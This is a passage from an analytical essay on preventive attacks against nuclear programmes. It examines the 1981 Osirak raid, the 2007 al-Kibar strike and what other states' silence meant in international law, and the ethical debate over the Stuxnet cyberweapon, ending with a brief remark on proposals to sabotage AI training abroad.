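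Matt Nydell accepted that Israel credibly believed Iraq wanted a bomb and had the means to build one, and that Israel had no reasonable hope of stopping it peacefully. He still found the raid unlawful because it was aimed at power Iraq might gain later, not at an imminent attack. Anyone who agrees with him has no reason to change their legal verdict because of the 1991 discoveries that Iraq had wanted a bomb, which could change the minds only of people whose judgment depended more on the facts about Iraq.

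### The reversal after 1991

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors found the buildings of a covert Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, thanked the pilots who had bombed Osirak for making "our job easier in Desert Storm", the military name for the campaign. The United States had voted to condemn the raid ten years earlier.

Legal writers also defended the raid. Louis René Beres and Yoash Tsiddon-Chatto wrote in 1995 that without the "brilliant raid", Saddam's forces might have had atomic warheads in 1991, and they called the raid an act of law enforcement. D'Amato returned to the subject in 1996 with a new argument, that Israel had acted as a proxy for the international community. Ruys fairly asks what existing law could support this argument.

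Praise for the raid peaked between 2001 and 2003, when the Bush administration was defending preventive force and preparing to invade Iraq. Cheney, by then vice president, praised it, as did Donald Rumsfeld, Colin Powell and the White House spokesman Ari Fleischer. In September 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak said it had delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. That November the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that without the raid Iraq would have had nuclear weapons in the 1980s and might now own Kuwait and part of Iran. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the National Security Council, was more careful. He wrote in 2004 that the raid "merely set back" Saddam's programme, but by just enough to keep him from having a bomb in the war with Iran or the war over Kuwait.

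This is retrospective vindication, the claim that later discoveries show a condemned act to have been right. It assumes that Saddam wanted a bomb and would deceive inspectors to get one, which the inspectors' finds strongly supported. It also assumes that Osirak would have given him a bomb by 1991, and the finds provided very little evidence of that. The inspectors mainly uncovered equipment for enriching uranium, which Iraq had developed after the raid and which could not show what Iraq would have done with the reactor.

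The argument also depends on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait, which nobody was predicting in 1981. The raid looked so valuable in 1991 because the invasion had started a war in which an Iraqi bomb would have mattered enormously.

Official praise did not change the law. The Security Council never withdrew Resolution 487. In 2003 the United States justified its invasion of Iraq by claiming that older Council resolutions already authorised it, rather than by claiming self-defence, which was Israel's justification for the raid.

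### Whether the reactor could have produced a bomb

Few people examined the second step until the American political scientist Dan Reiter did so in 2005, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. He used accounts that the commentators of 1991 did not have, from several Iraqis who had worked on the programme or been close to it. He argues that Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium, that foreigners on the site would probably have noticed any attempt, and that the raid may have made Saddam more determined.

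Iraq had asked France for a reactor that could have yielded plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France sold it a research reactor cooled by ordinary water instead. This type has few spare neutrons, so it makes little plutonium. To make more, Iraq would have had to put extra uranium inside the core or in a blanket around it. The estimates Reiter collects of how much plutonium this would have produced vary enormously. The last column assumes 5 kilograms per bomb, which is enough only for a very sophisticated design, so a first Iraqi bomb would probably have taken longer.

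| Who made the estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to reach 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| CIA, with a uranium blanket | 10 kg | 6 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, so the raid can look urgent or pointless depending on which row one chooses. The Congressional Research Service was even more pessimistic about Iraq's prospects, estimating 10 to 30 years for one warhead. All of these estimates assume that nobody noticed the work, but the CIA thought that Iraq would have had difficulty building a blanket without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

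Reiter's second argument, which I think is his best, addresses that assumption. French technicians worked at the site all the time and filed daily reports. Making one bomb's worth of plutonium would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, each rod a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms. It would also have used more fuel than research did, and the fuel came from France, which had promised to cut off supplies if Iraq misused the reactor.

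Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector, told Congress in 1981 that the inspections were too weak and that the plans did not provide for cameras. Reiter replies that the detailed inspection agreement was still unwritten because the reactor was not yet running, and that it would very likely have included cameras. He also notes that some French technicians stayed on site when Iraq shut out the inspectors in 1980, and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

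Iraq had agreed to let French technicians inspect the site until 1989, a date Reiter mentions only in a note. A defender of the raid could argue that by then Iraq might have had a working reactor, an experienced staff and fewer foreigners watching. Reiter could reply that France controlled the fuel, but that depends on France standing firm, and it had already given way once. France had tried to supply Caramel, a lower-enriched fuel poorly suited to bomb-making, but Iraq refused it, and in 1980 France sent about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent.

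That shipment of French uranium fuel was itself a danger, as Israel had feared, and the raid did not destroy it. After invading Kuwait, Iraq tried to turn the uranium into a weapon in a crash programme, but failed.

### The programme that followed

The Norwegian scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists after the 2003 invasion, published the most detailed reassessment, *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found that the raid had "mixed effects". It set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced that programme onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite a great deal of waste, Iraq stood on the threshold of a weapons capability ten years later.

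She describes the programme on the eve of the raid as "directionless and disorganized". RealClearWorld's *Why "Osirak" Won't Work on Iran* (2011) quotes her calling the political push for a weapon "inconsistent at best". Saddam had jailed two of his leading nuclear scientists, and the war with Iran was using up money. By September 1981, three months after the raid, Iraq had a secret programme with its own organisation and staff, ample funds and a clear order from Saddam, according to an article of hers quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011).

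One of the jailed scientists was the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar. Saddam brought him back in September 1981 to work on the programme, which he later ran. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel "without something to deter them with". Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the NPT, reasoning that leaving would reveal Iraq's intentions. Inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while the real work continued elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise their plants.

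Iraq's response to the Osirak strike is the clearest known case of displacement, where a programme moves to a hidden or different route after an attack. Iraq switched from plutonium to uranium, which it tried to enrich with centrifuges and with magnets that separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. The new sites had neither the French engineers nor the IAEA inspectors who had been present at Osirak.

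Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, well above the tenfold rise that Sullivan cites. Ford (2004), in *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis more favourable to the raid, gives 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years. Reiter and Ford both rely on Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist who left for the United States and is an unreliable source. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal, who defected in 1995, called him a "professional liar", and the former inspector David Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think that he exaggerated. Reiter also cites Jafar's memoir, so there is little doubt that the programme grew, but the exact numbers are uncertain.

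Estimates of when Iraq would have had a bomb are more useful, because several people made them. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected these to be running by 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough uranium for one bomb. Albright thought Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year by 1997. Iraq also had to finish designing the weapon. In 1991 its scientists had still not mastered the explosive lenses that squeeze the core or the device that starts the chain reaction, and a plutonium bomb would have posed the same problems. Reiter therefore thinks that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

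Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq had no weapons programme before the raid, while Reiter says that it had a weak one. Reiter thinks the Iraqi physicist Imad Khadduri probably exaggerates when he claims that the weapons work began only afterwards. In 1975 Saddam publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Records that American forces captured after 2003 show Saddam telling aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. Ramberg reports this but still concludes that Osirak could not have met that need.

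So Israel had used bad quotations to support a largely true belief about Saddam's wishes. This helps the case for the raid a little on the fact-relative test. But Israel had also claimed that this reactor would soon give him the means to fulfil them, and on the available evidence that claim was probably wrong.

### Those who still credit the raid

In 2004 Jeremy Tamsett wrote what Reiter considers the best defence of the raid. He notes that Iraq had no bomb in 1991, and argues that by destroying the reactor, Israel pushed Iraq from plutonium into uranium enrichment, where it ran into problems it could not solve in time. He adds that enrichment used resources that might have gone into secret plutonium reactors, and that the raid drew attention to Iraq and made sensitive equipment harder to buy.

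Reiter has a fair answer to the last two points. Iraq did start planning a secret reactor in 1985, but only after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, and it meant to use parts salvaged from the wreck. The plans never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq also bought a good deal abroad in the 1980s, including a Japanese high-speed camera for weapons work and, most importantly, the German centrifuge technology.

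Tamsett's first point is harder to dismiss, and Braut-Hegghammer's work partly supports it, since she agrees that the new route was slower. But whether the raid delayed Iraq depends on what would have happened without it. If Iraq would have made plutonium at Osirak undetected, the raid set it back by years. If French technicians would have caught it, or if the programme would have kept drifting, the raid caused no delay and gave Iraq a reason to start in earnest. In the earlier calculation, the share of the risk removed is above zero in the first case and below zero in the second.

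Reiter considers the objection that successful inspections might also have driven Saddam to build a bomb in secret. He answers that the raid had that effect anyway, and probably sooner. This is reasonable, but he thereby concedes that a secret programme might have come even without the raid, and nobody can say when.

The witnesses also have their own interests. Scientists who served Saddam have some reason to say that Israel's attack prompted the arms programme, and exiles who wanted him overthrown had reason to say he was close to a bomb. Hamza said that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990 if Israel had not attacked, but also that Israel "made a mistake" because it "relieved Saddam of any problems" with the treaty.

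People arguing about Iran have since used both readings. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid and later led Israel's military intelligence, wrote in a 2012 article urging action against Iran that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* objects that he leaves out what Iraq did after 1981. The objection is correct, and the omission is serious. On the other side, RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes Colin Kahl, an American defence scholar, who wrote that the raid increased Saddam's determination to get a deterrent and gave his scientists a chance to organise themselves better. Messmer (2024), in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, goes further and calls the raid a self-fulfilling prophecy.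 That seems too strong to me, given what Saddam was telling his aides before it.

### What all sides now accept

Both camps agree that Israel destroyed the reactor, that Iraq never rebuilt it, and that Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret but had none when the Gulf War began in January 1991. *Striking Osirak*, a Jerusalem Post opinion article that defends the Begin doctrine, grants that the raid's Israeli opponents were right to predict that Iraq would try to start again, and claims only that the raid "did buy time".

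There is also little dispute that inspections finally ended the programme. Coalition aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 but missed significant parts of them, because nobody outside Iraq knew the full extent of the enrichment work. Inspectors with orders to dismantle the programme then did so on the ground. The Jerusalem Post article credits the inspections with keeping Saddam from ever getting a warhead, and so does Ramberg, who thinks the 1981 raid spurred Saddam on. The inspectors could go in only because Saddam had invaded Kuwait and lost.

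Ford believes the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program, and Reiter doubts that it did so by much, but neither expects anyone to repeat even its limited success. Osirak was a single building above ground in a known place. Reiter names Iraq, North Korea and Iran among the governments that learned from the raid to scatter and hide the facilities they built next.

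## Al-Kibar: what the silence of other states meant

Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, like Osirak, was a single building above ground, but Syria had kept it secret. The Security Council, which had unanimously condemned the Osirak raid in Resolution 487, did not discuss the strike that destroyed al-Kibar in September 2007. Some lawyers have since suggested that governments had come to tolerate preventive attacks on nuclear programmes, at least in extreme cases. Whether that is true depends on why governments kept quiet.

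### A reactor without its two plants

According to the CIA, Syria had modelled the building on the reactor that North Korea used to make plutonium for its bombs. Spector and Cohen think the design strongly influenced how outsiders saw the case. Osirak was designed for research, whereas Syria had copied a reactor built to make plutonium.

The CIA had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons programme because it had found neither the fuel plant nor the reprocessing plant that a bomb would require. Analysts use such phrases to grade their evidence, so the rating did not mean they thought a programme unlikely.

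The gaps also left room for another account of who the plutonium was for. In June 2008 the German weekly *Der Spiegel* cited intelligence documents indicating that the reactor was part of a joint weapons project led by Iran, with Syria and North Korea as partners. That would hardly have reassured Israel, but Israel would then have needed to prove Iran's intentions, not just Syria's.

### Washington declines and Israel goes ahead

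George W. Bush recalls in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked him to bomb the reactor. Bush declined because his intelligence agencies would not vouch for a weapons programme. He proposed exposing the reactor and pressing Syria to dismantle it, keeping military force as a fallback, but Olmert told him this was not enough.

Bush and Olmert had much the same evidence. Bush, four years after invading Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, wanted proof of a weapons programme. Olmert thought it enough that the reactor had no plausible peaceful use. They could have agreed on the probabilities and still reached different conclusions, because Israel would have been the likelier target and so had reason to act on weaker evidence. But this reasoning lets the most frightened state apply the lowest standard of proof, and in 1981 many governments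 had objected to letting each state judge for itself when it had a right to strike.

Accounts differ on how far Washington approved. The officials who briefed journalists in April 2008 said that Israel had neither asked for a green light nor received one. Chachko, drawing on Israeli interviews published in 2018, writes that the United States turned a blind eye and implicitly encouraged the operation. Both accounts can be true, since a government can let an ally see that it won't object to an attack without authorising it.

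Israel never took its evidence to the IAEA. Spector and Cohen reconstruct the likely reasons. Syria could have delayed the inspectors, removed evidence and claimed that the site was peaceful, as Israel thought Iran had been doing. Israel might have had to reveal its sources, and Syria would certainly have put heavy defences around the building. Iran had by then ignored two Security Council resolutions ordering it to stop enriching uranium. These are good reasons to expect diplomacy to fail, but Condoleezza Rice, explaining the Bush administration's own doctrine in 2002, had said that nobody should strike first without exhausting other means.

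The Israeli government said nothing about the raid and barred the Israeli press from reporting on it, and the Bush administration ordered its officials not to discuss it. The Israeli leaders interviewed in 2018 said they had wanted to avoid a war. They hoped that if nobody claimed the strike, President Bashar al-Assad could deny losing a reactor and would not have to retaliate. Assad did not retaliate, and he told the BBC that Israel had hit a military building under construction. Within weeks Syria had razed the ruins and put up a new building on the spot.

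### Who spoke and who did not

After Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, the Security Council heard some 40 speeches, all fiercely critical of Israel. After the al-Kibar strike in September 2007, Syria complained only that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped explosives in a remote area. North Korea strongly condemned the attack, which some Western newspapers took as a sign that its own people had been at the site. Spector and Cohen, writing in 2008, found no other state that had condemned it. No other Arab government commented, and the Egyptian paper *Al-Ahram Weekly* called this "the synchronized silence of the Arab world".

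The silence is more interesting after 24 April 2008, when the CIA released a 12-minute video and briefed the press in detail. The Security Council met the next day to renew the mandate of a committee that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The meeting's official summary mentions neither the Israeli attack nor the Syrian reactor. From 28 April to 9 May, delegates met in Geneva to prepare for a review of the NPT. The United States and Canada criticised Syria and North Korea there without mentioning that Israel had bombed the site. Syria didn't mention the bombing either, and its delegate affirmed his country's "continual commitment" to its treaty obligations.

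Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, was the main exception. He deplored the failure of the United States and Israel to give his agency their information in time, and said that Israel's unilateral use of force undermined "the due process of verification". He did not say that Israel had broken the law on self-defence. When he repeated the criticism to the IAEA's board in June, its members did not debate it.

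The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly African, Asian and Latin American countries, did eventually condemn the strike. At its 2012 summit it called the attack "a flagrant violation of the UN Charter", which writers who describe the silence as unbroken tend to miss. But the same paragraph of its summit document welcomed Syria's cooperation with the IAEA. The agency's board had reported Syria to the Security Council a year earlier for failing to cooperate, so the condemnation is hard to read as a careful judgment of the case.

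### Acquiescence

A state's silence often has no legal meaning, but it can count as accepting a legal claim if the circumstances called for a reaction. Lawyers call this acquiescence. Part of the law on force is custom, which grows out of what states do in the belief that the law permits it (*opinio juris*). If Israel had acted on a claimed right to destroy nuclear programmes early, and other states had accepted the claim by saying nothing, the law might have begun to change.

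Chachko says it would be unwise to conclude that the silent states supported such a right. But al-Kibar was secret, military and close to Israel, and Syria and Israel were hostile to each other, so the argument that Israel had one last chance to stop an existential threat was more plausible than it had been for Osirak. She suggests the muted response could mean that some governments might be open to early self-defence in circumstances this extreme.

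Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, answered her the next day in Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence*. His argument goes like this:

1. A new customary right needs both practice and *opinio juris*.
2. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, ruling on American intervention in Nicaragua, held that it could not ascribe to states legal views that they do not themselves advance.
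3. Israel had offered no legal justification for the strike, in 2007 or since.
4. Other states therefore had no legal claim to answer, so nothing called for a reaction and their silence accepted nothing.

Heller adds that silence had no legal consequences for the Non-Aligned states, which had denounced pre-emptive self-defence as recently as 2005. He finds it hard to believe they would have kept quiet if Israel had claimed a right to it.

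Chachko replied by quoting the International Law Commission, the UN body that sets out customary law in writing. Under its draft conclusions, failing to react over time may be evidence that states accept a practice as law, if they were in a position to react and "the circumstances called for some reaction". The commission's commentary mentions practices that affect the silent state's own interests, and it does not say that the acting state must first give a legal justification. So the strike itself, or Israel's later admission, might have been enough to call for a reaction. Chachko also pointed out that Heller was guessing at the motives of silent governments as much as she was.

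Heller has the stronger legal argument. If silence about an unexplained act could create a right, a state could change the law by acting in secret, and other states would have to protest at every rumour to prevent it. The commentary leaves some room for Chachko's argument, but the strike most obviously harmed Syria's interests, and Syria had its own reasons for not pressing the matter. Heller also notes that Israel may have thought the attack unlawful and carried it out anyway, which would, if anything, count against the supposed right.

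Lawyers had reached similar conclusions before Israel admitted the strike. Lederman, in *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, asked whether covert acts can shape customary law. Marko Milanovic replied that custom forms in public, through claims and reactions, so an act that nobody publicly justifies does not shape it. He allowed that states might reinterpret the incident later, since new custom often starts as a breach of the old. Craig Martin went further and suggested that a government usually acts covertly because it knows it is breaking the law.

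Dan Joyner, a specialist in the law of nuclear non-proliferation, made the strongest statement on the other side. In Arms Control Law's *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense*, written in 2013 after Israel had bombed missiles in Syria, he said the facts of 2007 "probably support general acquiescence". He thought a right to limited strikes of this kind was emerging, though he did not endorse the trend. But his account of custom requires *opinio juris* (a belief that the act is lawful) from the acting state, and Israel had not yet admitted the 2007 strike. He also doubted that many governments would condemn the missile strikes. On 7 May 2013 the Non-Aligned Movement's coordinating bureau condemned them "in the strongest possible terms", which Joyner attributed mostly to its members' hostility to Israel.

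### Why governments kept quiet

None of this shows what governments privately thought. They may have been more tolerant than in 1981, even if their tolerance had no legal effect, so the question remains how well other explanations for their silence fit the record.

The low number of casualties at al-Kibar cannot explain much of the silence. Green (2007) notes in *An unusual silence* that early reports suggested no one had died, but the Osirak raid also killed few people, and almost every government condemned it.

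Israel's deniability explains the silence of the first seven months well, because a government that wanted to protest would have had to accuse Israel of something that neither Israel nor Syria would describe. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian ambassador, said in June 2008 that governments in the region had lacked authoritative information and would be more likely to speak once the IAEA had finished its first investigation. A lack of information explains the later silence less well. The CIA had already published its case when Fahmy spoke, and the IAEA reached its own conclusion in 2011, but little followed apart from the Non-Aligned statement.

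Dislike of Syria also helps explain the silence. Syria was isolated and close to Iran, and many Arab governments may have been pleased to see it lose a nuclear programme. Chachko also mentions the Assad government's violence against its own civilians, but the civil war began in 2011, so that violence can only explain why few people complained when Israel admitted the strike in 2018. If dislike was the main reason, the silence is a poor guide to how governments would react to an attack on a less isolated country.

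Syria's breach of its treaty duties best explains the contrast with Osirak. Iraq had declared its reactor, but Syria had concealed one, so a government that defended Syria would have seemed to excuse the concealment. Spector and Cohen think that violations by Iraq, Iran and North Korea had also weakened faith in inspections. They call silence "a convenient, noncommittal reaction" and doubt that it amounted to an endorsement, but they take its persistence as a sign that states were becoming cautiously more tolerant of preventive force. Israel had apparently helped bring about the silence by privately showing its evidence to several important governments.

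Other states' silence about the strike may not mean that they approved of it. The members of the Security Council also said nothing about Syria's secret reactor at a meeting on 25 April 2008 about stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and nobody would infer that they approved of the reactor. It seems more likely that most governments saw no advantage in raising the subject.

### The 2011 finding and the 2018 admission

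In May 2011 the head of the IAEA reported that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The board then found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. These findings strengthened Israel's claim that it had bombed a reactor, but they concerned Syria's conduct and did not address whether Israel should have gone to the agency before attacking.

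ElBaradei's complaint looks stronger because the inspectors needed so long. If the United States and Israel had shared what they knew, the IAEA could have asked to see the building while it was still standing. Its inspectors first visited in June 2008, after Israel had bombed the site and Syria had cleared it, and the agency took almost three more years to conclude that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Even then some sceptics were unconvinced, including a reader of Joyner's post who argued in 2013 that the processed uranium found at the site might have come from munitions.

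Israel acknowledged the strike on 21 March 2018. Green had argued in 2007 that Israel was staying silent to avoid legal scrutiny, because it knew from 1981 how much a weak legal case would harm it. Chachko thinks the interviews published in 2018 refute this explanation, and they do show that the leaders kept silent mainly to avoid a war with Syria. But that motive had largely gone by 2018, and Israel still gave no legal justification. Chachko found only one reference to lawyers in the accounts, a brief mention that the attorney general had helped to draft the decision. Green's suspicion may therefore be partly right, though Israel also had little reason to reopen the argument when it faced no protest.

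### The Islamic State argument

Islamic State later controlled the area where the reactor had stood. Chachko notes that the group might have captured the reactor if Israel had not destroyed it.

This argument vindicates the strike only in retrospect. It cannot support the evidence-relative case, since nobody in 2007 could have known that Syria would collapse into civil war and lose that territory to jihadists. The argument has some force on the facts, but it assumes that Syria would have started the reactor, kept it running or left its fuel there as the fighting approached, and then lost it. Assad's army might well have defended a plutonium reactor harder than empty desert. Capturing the reactor would not have given Islamic State a bomb, because it would still have had to extract the plutonium. The more realistic danger was that the group could have scattered the radioactive waste in the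 fuel.

That danger counts in favour of the strike, but the strike left a good deal of nuclear material in Syria. In June 2015 the American physicist David Albright and two colleagues published a report, listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Syria*, on how the group's advance had revived Syria's unresolved nuclear issues. They were right to worry, because tonnes of uranium fuel were still hidden in the country.

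### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in late 2024, and the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, agreed in June 2025 to give the IAEA unrestricted access. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that samples inspectors took in 2024 at places connected with the reactor contained uranium from human activity.

The larger discovery came a year later, after the new government told the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about a site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors who went there in August had to "tear down walls" to reach the hidden material, according to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, and that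 the agency identified the reactor as a gas-cooled type that uses graphite to slow its neutrons. The agency also established that Syria had built a plant to make the fuel. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) lists the plant among the facilities that the old government had failed to report.

So one of the two plants that the CIA could not find in 2007 did exist, but it is less clear whether the second did. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* reports that the IAEA found Syria had planned to extract plutonium, but does not say that Syria ever ran a plant to do so. Grossi said that the reactor was "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but cautioned that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). Press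 accounts of the agency's confidential report disagree about whether it still calls the building only "very likely" a reactor.

These finds help Israel's case more than the Iraqi finds of 1991 did. Inspectors in Iraq mostly uncovered a programme that had grown up after the raid, whereas the Syrian fuel was meant for the reactor that Israel bombed. But the finds cannot add to what Israel knew in 2007, and they do not show that Syria was close to a weapon, since it still had no known way of extracting plutonium. The strike also revealed little about the rest of the programme, and the fuel stayed hidden for almost 19 years, during most of which Syria was at war.

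Syria's behaviour after the raid gives some support to Israel's expectation that inspections would have failed, because the Assad government never explained itself to the IAEA. But lying about a building that inspectors could enter would have been harder than lying about one that had been destroyed. Grossi also thinks it "very possible" that the Syrians set off explosions of their own to hinder an investigation, according to Al-Monitor.

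The IAEA's board declared on 9 September 2026, with no state objecting, that Syria was no longer in breach. Pescali (2026), in *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance*, objects that the board closed the file while excavation continued and without explaining who in North Korea had supplied the project. No UN panel remains to pursue that question, and Grossi said he had no mandate to do so, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast. No one has established whether Syria wanted the plutonium for itself or was making it partly for Iran, as *Der Spiegel*'s documents suggested.

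## Stuxnet: sabotage by computer code

The makers of Stuxnet, like Israel at Osirak and al-Kibar, wanted to keep a hostile government from getting the material for a bomb. They used no aircraft or explosives and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. For those reasons, some ethicists who would normally condemn a preventive attack defended this one. Their case relies on claims that the worm did little harm, took the place of a worse attack and significantly set back Iran's nuclear program. The last of these claims has held up worst.

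### What the worm did and who made it

Stuxnet made centrifuges at Natanz fail while the operators saw normal readings. Singer (2015), in *Stuxnet and Its Hidden Lessons on the Ethics of Cyberweapons*, describes engineers who blamed chance and replaced the broken centrifuges, but the replacements broke too. Later the engineers wondered whether someone was selling them faulty parts.

No government has claimed responsibility for Stuxnet. Experts first inferred that a state was behind the worm because few others could have paid for the skill it required. *Just Short of Cyberwar* (Lewis, 2020) quotes analysts who in 2010 listed six countries with the expertise and the motive: the United States, Israel, Britain, Russia, China and France. In January 2011 the New York Times reported that Stuxnet was a joint Israeli-American project and that Israel had tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, according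 to a summary in the security expert Bruce Schneier's *More Stuxnet News*. In June 2012 the newspaper's David Sanger published a fuller account, based on leaks, of a joint operation called "Olympic Games". Most writers on the subject have since treated American and Israeli responsibility as settled. The evidence is good, but it comes from the press, and neither government has had to respond to it.

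Begin claimed responsibility for the Osirak raid within two days, and journalists and officials soon found flaws in his evidence. No government claimed Stuxnet, so nobody could examine the attacker's evidence in the same way. The just war tradition requires a public declaration by a legitimate authority, but George Lucas, who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy, admits that cyberattacks tend to come with "plausible deniability" instead.

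### The case in its favour

Lucas gave the fullest defence. Lucas (2011), in *Permissible Preventive Cyber Warfare*, a lecture at Oxford, looked at four cyberattacks that had already happened and asked which of them reasonable people could accept. He rejected the attacks on Estonia in 2007, which he thought had probably come from Russia, because their cause was the moving of a war statue and their targets were civilians. He accepted Russia's cyberattacks during its war with Georgia in 2008, Israel's on Syrian air defences before the al-Kibar raid, and Stuxnet. From these judgments he derived conditions under which even a preventive cyberattack is permissible:

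- it aims mainly or only at military targets;
- it weakens an enemy's ability to do something highly destructive, such as building and using a nuclear weapon;
- it neither targets nor harms civilians or the services they depend on;
- the attacker has tried every reasonable alternative, and further delay would make things worse.

With this method, a mistake about a case becomes a mistake in the rule drawn from it. Lucas accepted the strike on Syria partly because he thought the two sides had tried diplomacy, but Olmert had rejected Bush's diplomatic plan.

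Singer, an American writer on military technology, compares Stuxnet, which broke centrifuges and hurt nobody, with the Israeli bombing of Osirak, which by his count killed eleven people, though Ruys gives four. He thinks Stuxnet's makers achieved a kind of discrimination "never previously possible in a weapon", because the code did nothing on computers that were not connected to equipment like that at Natanz. A reviewer of Lucas's later book wrote in *The values and moral quandaries of cyber war* (The Christian Century) that Stuxnet "could be one of the most ethical weapons to date".

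Others went less far. The American philosopher Dipert (2010), in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare*, says that if a preventive attack is ever justified, it will probably be something like a cyberattack, since that can avoid the usual death and destruction. He does not say that Stuxnet was justified. The philosopher Steven Lee (2014), in *The Ethics of Cyberattack*, argues that just war theory can mostly deal with cyberattacks as it stands. In his view, a cyberattack outside an existing war is an act of war only if it does enough physical damage. He contrasts Stuxnet, which was meant to break things, with Flame, which was apparently meant only to collect information. On his account, being made of code does not exempt Stuxnet, and its makers may have to meet the same standards as people who drop bombs.

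The most persuasive argument for Stuxnet compares it with the bombing that might have happened instead. Arquilla's *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?* suggests that the worm may have dissuaded Israel from an Osirak-style raid on Iran and gained time for the 2015 nuclear agreement. If sabotage could do nearly as much as bombs without killing anyone, there seems little reason to prefer bombs. In the earlier invented example, the bombing had to remove 20 per cent of the danger to save as many lives as it took. An attack that kills nobody and provokes nobody has to remove only a little of the danger to save lives overall. If it cuts a 10 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths by one hundredth, to 9.9 per cent, it saves 100 lives on average.

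### Strangers' computers and copied code

Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz. Singer reports that it infected thousands of computers in countries including India and the United States, and that only about 60 per cent of the infections were in Iran. At first this made the attack look reckless, and some observers thought the weapon had missed its target and spread out of control. Dipert, writing as the news broke, noted that it had spread around the world but had apparently done little or no damage in Iran.

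Opinion changed once experts had analyzed the code and found that it stayed inactive on other people's machines and that its makers had set it to erase itself in 2012. Singer says that the verdict depends on whether one cares more about the thousands of people whose computers were infected or about how little damage the code did. But these concerns don't carry equal weight. The owners had not agreed to carry someone else's weapon, and until the experts had finished, nobody could assure them that it was harmless. Infecting their computers wronged them, though far less than killing a bystander would have.

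Ralph Langner, the German specialist who identified Stuxnet's target, worried more about what would happen to the code after the attack. Anyone who found it on a computer could study how it worked and build something similar. Singer quotes him as saying that Stuxnet might be a "textbook example" of a just war approach but had also "opened Pandora's box". In 2011, Langner said he was already seeing parts of the code reused against industry elsewhere.

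Lucas disagreed, arguing that a weapon like Stuxnet had probably taken hundreds of experts a couple of years to make, so terrorists and teenagers would not manage it. Arquilla adds that such weapons are "wasting assets", because defenders patch the holes once they know about them. These are good answers to the fear that someone will use the same weapon again, but much weaker answers to the worry that other governments, which do have hundreds of experts, will learn from it.

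Lucas described a decision that suggests the Americans took that worry seriously. In 2011 the United States considered a cyberattack on Libya's air defences before NATO began bombing, but decided against it. One explanation was that it had no time to prepare. Another was that it had suitable weapons but did not want to reveal its capabilities for so minor a purpose.

### Whether bloodless force is too easy

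A government that can damage a rival without risking pilots, and deny it afterwards, has fewer reasons to hold back. Lucas raised this problem in his lecture, asking whether states might come to treat cyberattack as "the first and preferable resort" rather than the last. Arquilla expects that the ease of such attacks may lead to more of them. Proposals to sabotage AI training abroad are attractive for the same reasons and carry the same risk of making attacks more common.

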